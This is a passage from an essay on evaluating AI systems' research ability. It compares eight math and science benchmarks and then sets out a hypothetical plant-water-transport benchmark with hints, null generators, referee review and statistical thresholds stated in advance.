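Repeated attempts can also help. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts. One of those successes is left out because it drew attention to the problem, which leaves five. If Sol failed in five new attempts, a difference this large in Astra's favor would occur only 0.4% of the time if the two models were equally good at the problem. This would be good evidence that Astra is better at problem 74, but it would be little evidence about the other 67 problems.

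Partial credit distinguishes between systems that all fail, but it can make scores less meaningful. No submission to *Into the Unknown* succeeded, yet GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the requirements specific to each research direction, compared with 44% for GLM-5.3. Many of the requirements concern records and procedure, so a system could score much higher without having better ideas.

Abram recommends problems whose difficulty a designer can adjust continuously, so that the results form a curve instead of a single score. This works best for artificial problems, because nobody can make a famous conjecture 20% easier and be sure that the easier version still matters.

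### Eight benchmarks compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence in the previous sections.

| Benchmark | Several fields | Stakes | Starting point | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ALPS* | Weak: all tasks concern one kind of equation | Weak: few people need the answers | Weak: hints only for easy laws | Strong: provers and Lean |
| *OEIS Open* | Weak: all tasks concern number sequences | Weak: most conjectures had little attention | Weak: no clue beyond the conjecture | Strong: Lean, with a few defective statements |
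| *HorizonMath* | Medium: eight areas, but a task may need only one | Medium: mostly unsolved, some from physics | Weak: no suggested direction | Medium: digits can match without a proof |
| *FrontierMath: Open Problems* | Weak: mostly combinatorics and number theory | Strong: mathematicians rated each problem in advance | Weak: required form of answer, but no direction | Medium: some verifiers proved unreliable |
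| *FrontierMath Erdős* | Weak: mostly combinatorics and number theory | Strong: Bloom chose problems worth a good paper | Weak: no clue beyond the conjecture | Strong: Lean |
| First Proof, second round | Medium: ten areas, one per problem | Medium: from real research, but already solved | Weak: no suggested direction | Medium: expert referees, who can disagree |
| *Into the Unknown* | Strong: some tasks combine fields, such as plasma physics and quantum computing | Medium: the scientists would consider a good result publishable | Strong: a direction, a paper, code and data | Medium: detailed conditions, but a model judge |
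| *MLS-Bench* | Weak: all tasks are in machine learning | Medium: better components would be useful | Medium: full baselines may invite imitation | Medium: measures performance, not novelty |

The three benchmarks with the strongest checks are all in mathematics, and none includes a starting direction. A designer could add directions to them without weakening the checks. Adding a strong check to *Into the Unknown* would be harder, because its conditions range from physics to the wording of a paper.

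### A benchmark on how plants move water

Suppose a team wants to test AI systems on how plants move and store water. The subject is harmless, matters to people who grow food in dry places, and draws on biology, fluid mechanics and the mathematics of networks. The numbers in this design are invented, except for the probabilities, which are calculated from them.

Scientists submit open questions along with the best published method for each. Before any AI system sees the questions, a panel of biologists, physicists and irrigation engineers rates how much an answer would matter. Specialists from each field then spend two weeks on the highest-rated questions, and the team drops any the specialists solve with their usual methods. The team keeps 40 questions, with at most two about the same mechanism, so that one insight can't produce a high score.

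The team also runs a pilot, using a model outside the comparison, to remove tasks that are much too easy. If it used one of the models being compared, it would remove the tasks that model could solve.

Another 20 tasks use simulated plants that follow rules the team invented, so these tasks are certain to have solutions. Abram calls this a planted structure. The team reports these results separately because rediscovering an invented rule has no value for botany. But if a system solves most of the planted tasks and none of the open ones, it can probably handle the format, and the real questions are too hard for it.

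In one of the open tasks, the system has to explain how a leaf could grow veins that keep working after an insect bites through one of them. It must write a rule that tells each vein when to thicken or wither, using only information from that vein and its immediate neighbours. The starting direction is:

> Try rules in which a vein responds to how much its flow varies, as well as to the average flow.

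This suggests where to look without giving the rule. The shuffled hint comes from a task about roots and has a similar length and form:

> Try rules in which a root responds to the nearest other root, as well as to the moisture around it.

The verifier grows veins in 50 leaf outlines that the system hasn't seen, then computes the flow of water before and after cutting each vein. A rule passes if it meets three conditions:

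- Every part of the leaf keeps at least half its water after any single cut away from the stalk.
- The veins use at least 10% less material than those from the best published rule.
- The loops in the network resemble those in scans of the real leaves more closely than the published rule's loops do.

Each system attempts every open task once with the true hint, once with the shuffled hint and once with no hint. It starts afresh each time, with $200 of computing, the same offline library, and 20 trial runs of the verifier on practice leaves. The final check runs only once. Including one attempt at each planted task, each system makes 140 attempts and uses at most $28,000 of computing.

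The limit is on money because running time is a poor measure of how much opportunity a model had. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol's papers met far more of the requirements than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, although Sol worked for a median of 2.9 hours per paper and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 19.5 hours.

Three null generators get the true hints and the same resources as the AI systems. One randomly varies the numbers in a simple rule, another joins terms from published rules, and the third submits the closest method in the library. The team compares each AI system with the best-performing generator and publishes the result of every attempt, including crashes and refusals.

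When a solution passes the verifier with the true hint, two people who know the literature look for an earlier source, helped by a model with web access. The team then rewrites the solution in a standard format and removes the system's name. It also adds a few published rules from obscure papers to see whether the referees recognize that they aren't new.

Three referees, one from each field, assess whether their own field's part of each solution is sound. They also check whether anyone has applied the idea to this problem before, so a method that is familiar in fluid mechanics can still be new to the study of leaves. The team accepts a solution if all three referees find it sound, at least two find an idea that goes beyond the hint and the published method, and nobody has found the whole solution in earlier work.

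If four AI systems produce about 50 passing solutions, and each solution gets three half-day reviews, the referees need 75 days in total. Without the verifier, they would have to review all 280 submissions made with the true hint, including those from the null generators, which would take 420 days.

### Results stated in advance

The main measure is the number of accepted solutions with the true hint. The team counts a system as innovative if its lead over the best null generator would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Ten solutions against two would qualify, and so would six against none. Four against none would be inconclusive, because chance would produce that split about 6% of the time.

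This table shows how the team interprets some typical results out of 40. In each case, the referees accept none of the null generator's solutions.

| Interpretation | Passes with true hint | Passes with shuffled hint | Passes with no hint | Best null generator's passes | Accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation that uses the hint | 12 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Innovation that doesn't need the hint | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
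| Random divergence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Hint that reveals too much | 30 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 1 |

A system's results count as random divergence only if its submissions rarely pass and also differ greatly from published methods. A system that passes just as rarely with ordinary ideas has failed without diverging. The planted tasks also help, because a system that fails most of those too may have had trouble with the format or the programming.

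With four systems, there is at most about an 8% chance that at least one system without insight qualifies by luck, so the team should repeat a surprising result on new tasks before relying on it.

Even a clear success would leave some questions unanswered. A rule that grows realistic veins in a computer may not be the one that leaves follow, and finding out would require experiments on living plants. The search for earlier work might miss a source that was in the system's training data. The design also can't show whether a system would have thought to ask about veins, because scientists chose the questions and wrote the hints.

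The benchmark would be poor at ranking good systems. If one system had twelve accepted solutions and another had nine, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time, even if the systems were equally good. Success with plants also wouldn't guarantee success in a field like chemistry, where the useful hints and available checks may be very different.

Some good ideas would also fail. If the loops in a leaf's veins exist mainly to support the leaf rather than protect its water supply, a system might submit a rule based on this idea that fails the damage test. The verifier would reject the rule, and referees would see it only if someone went back to read the failures.
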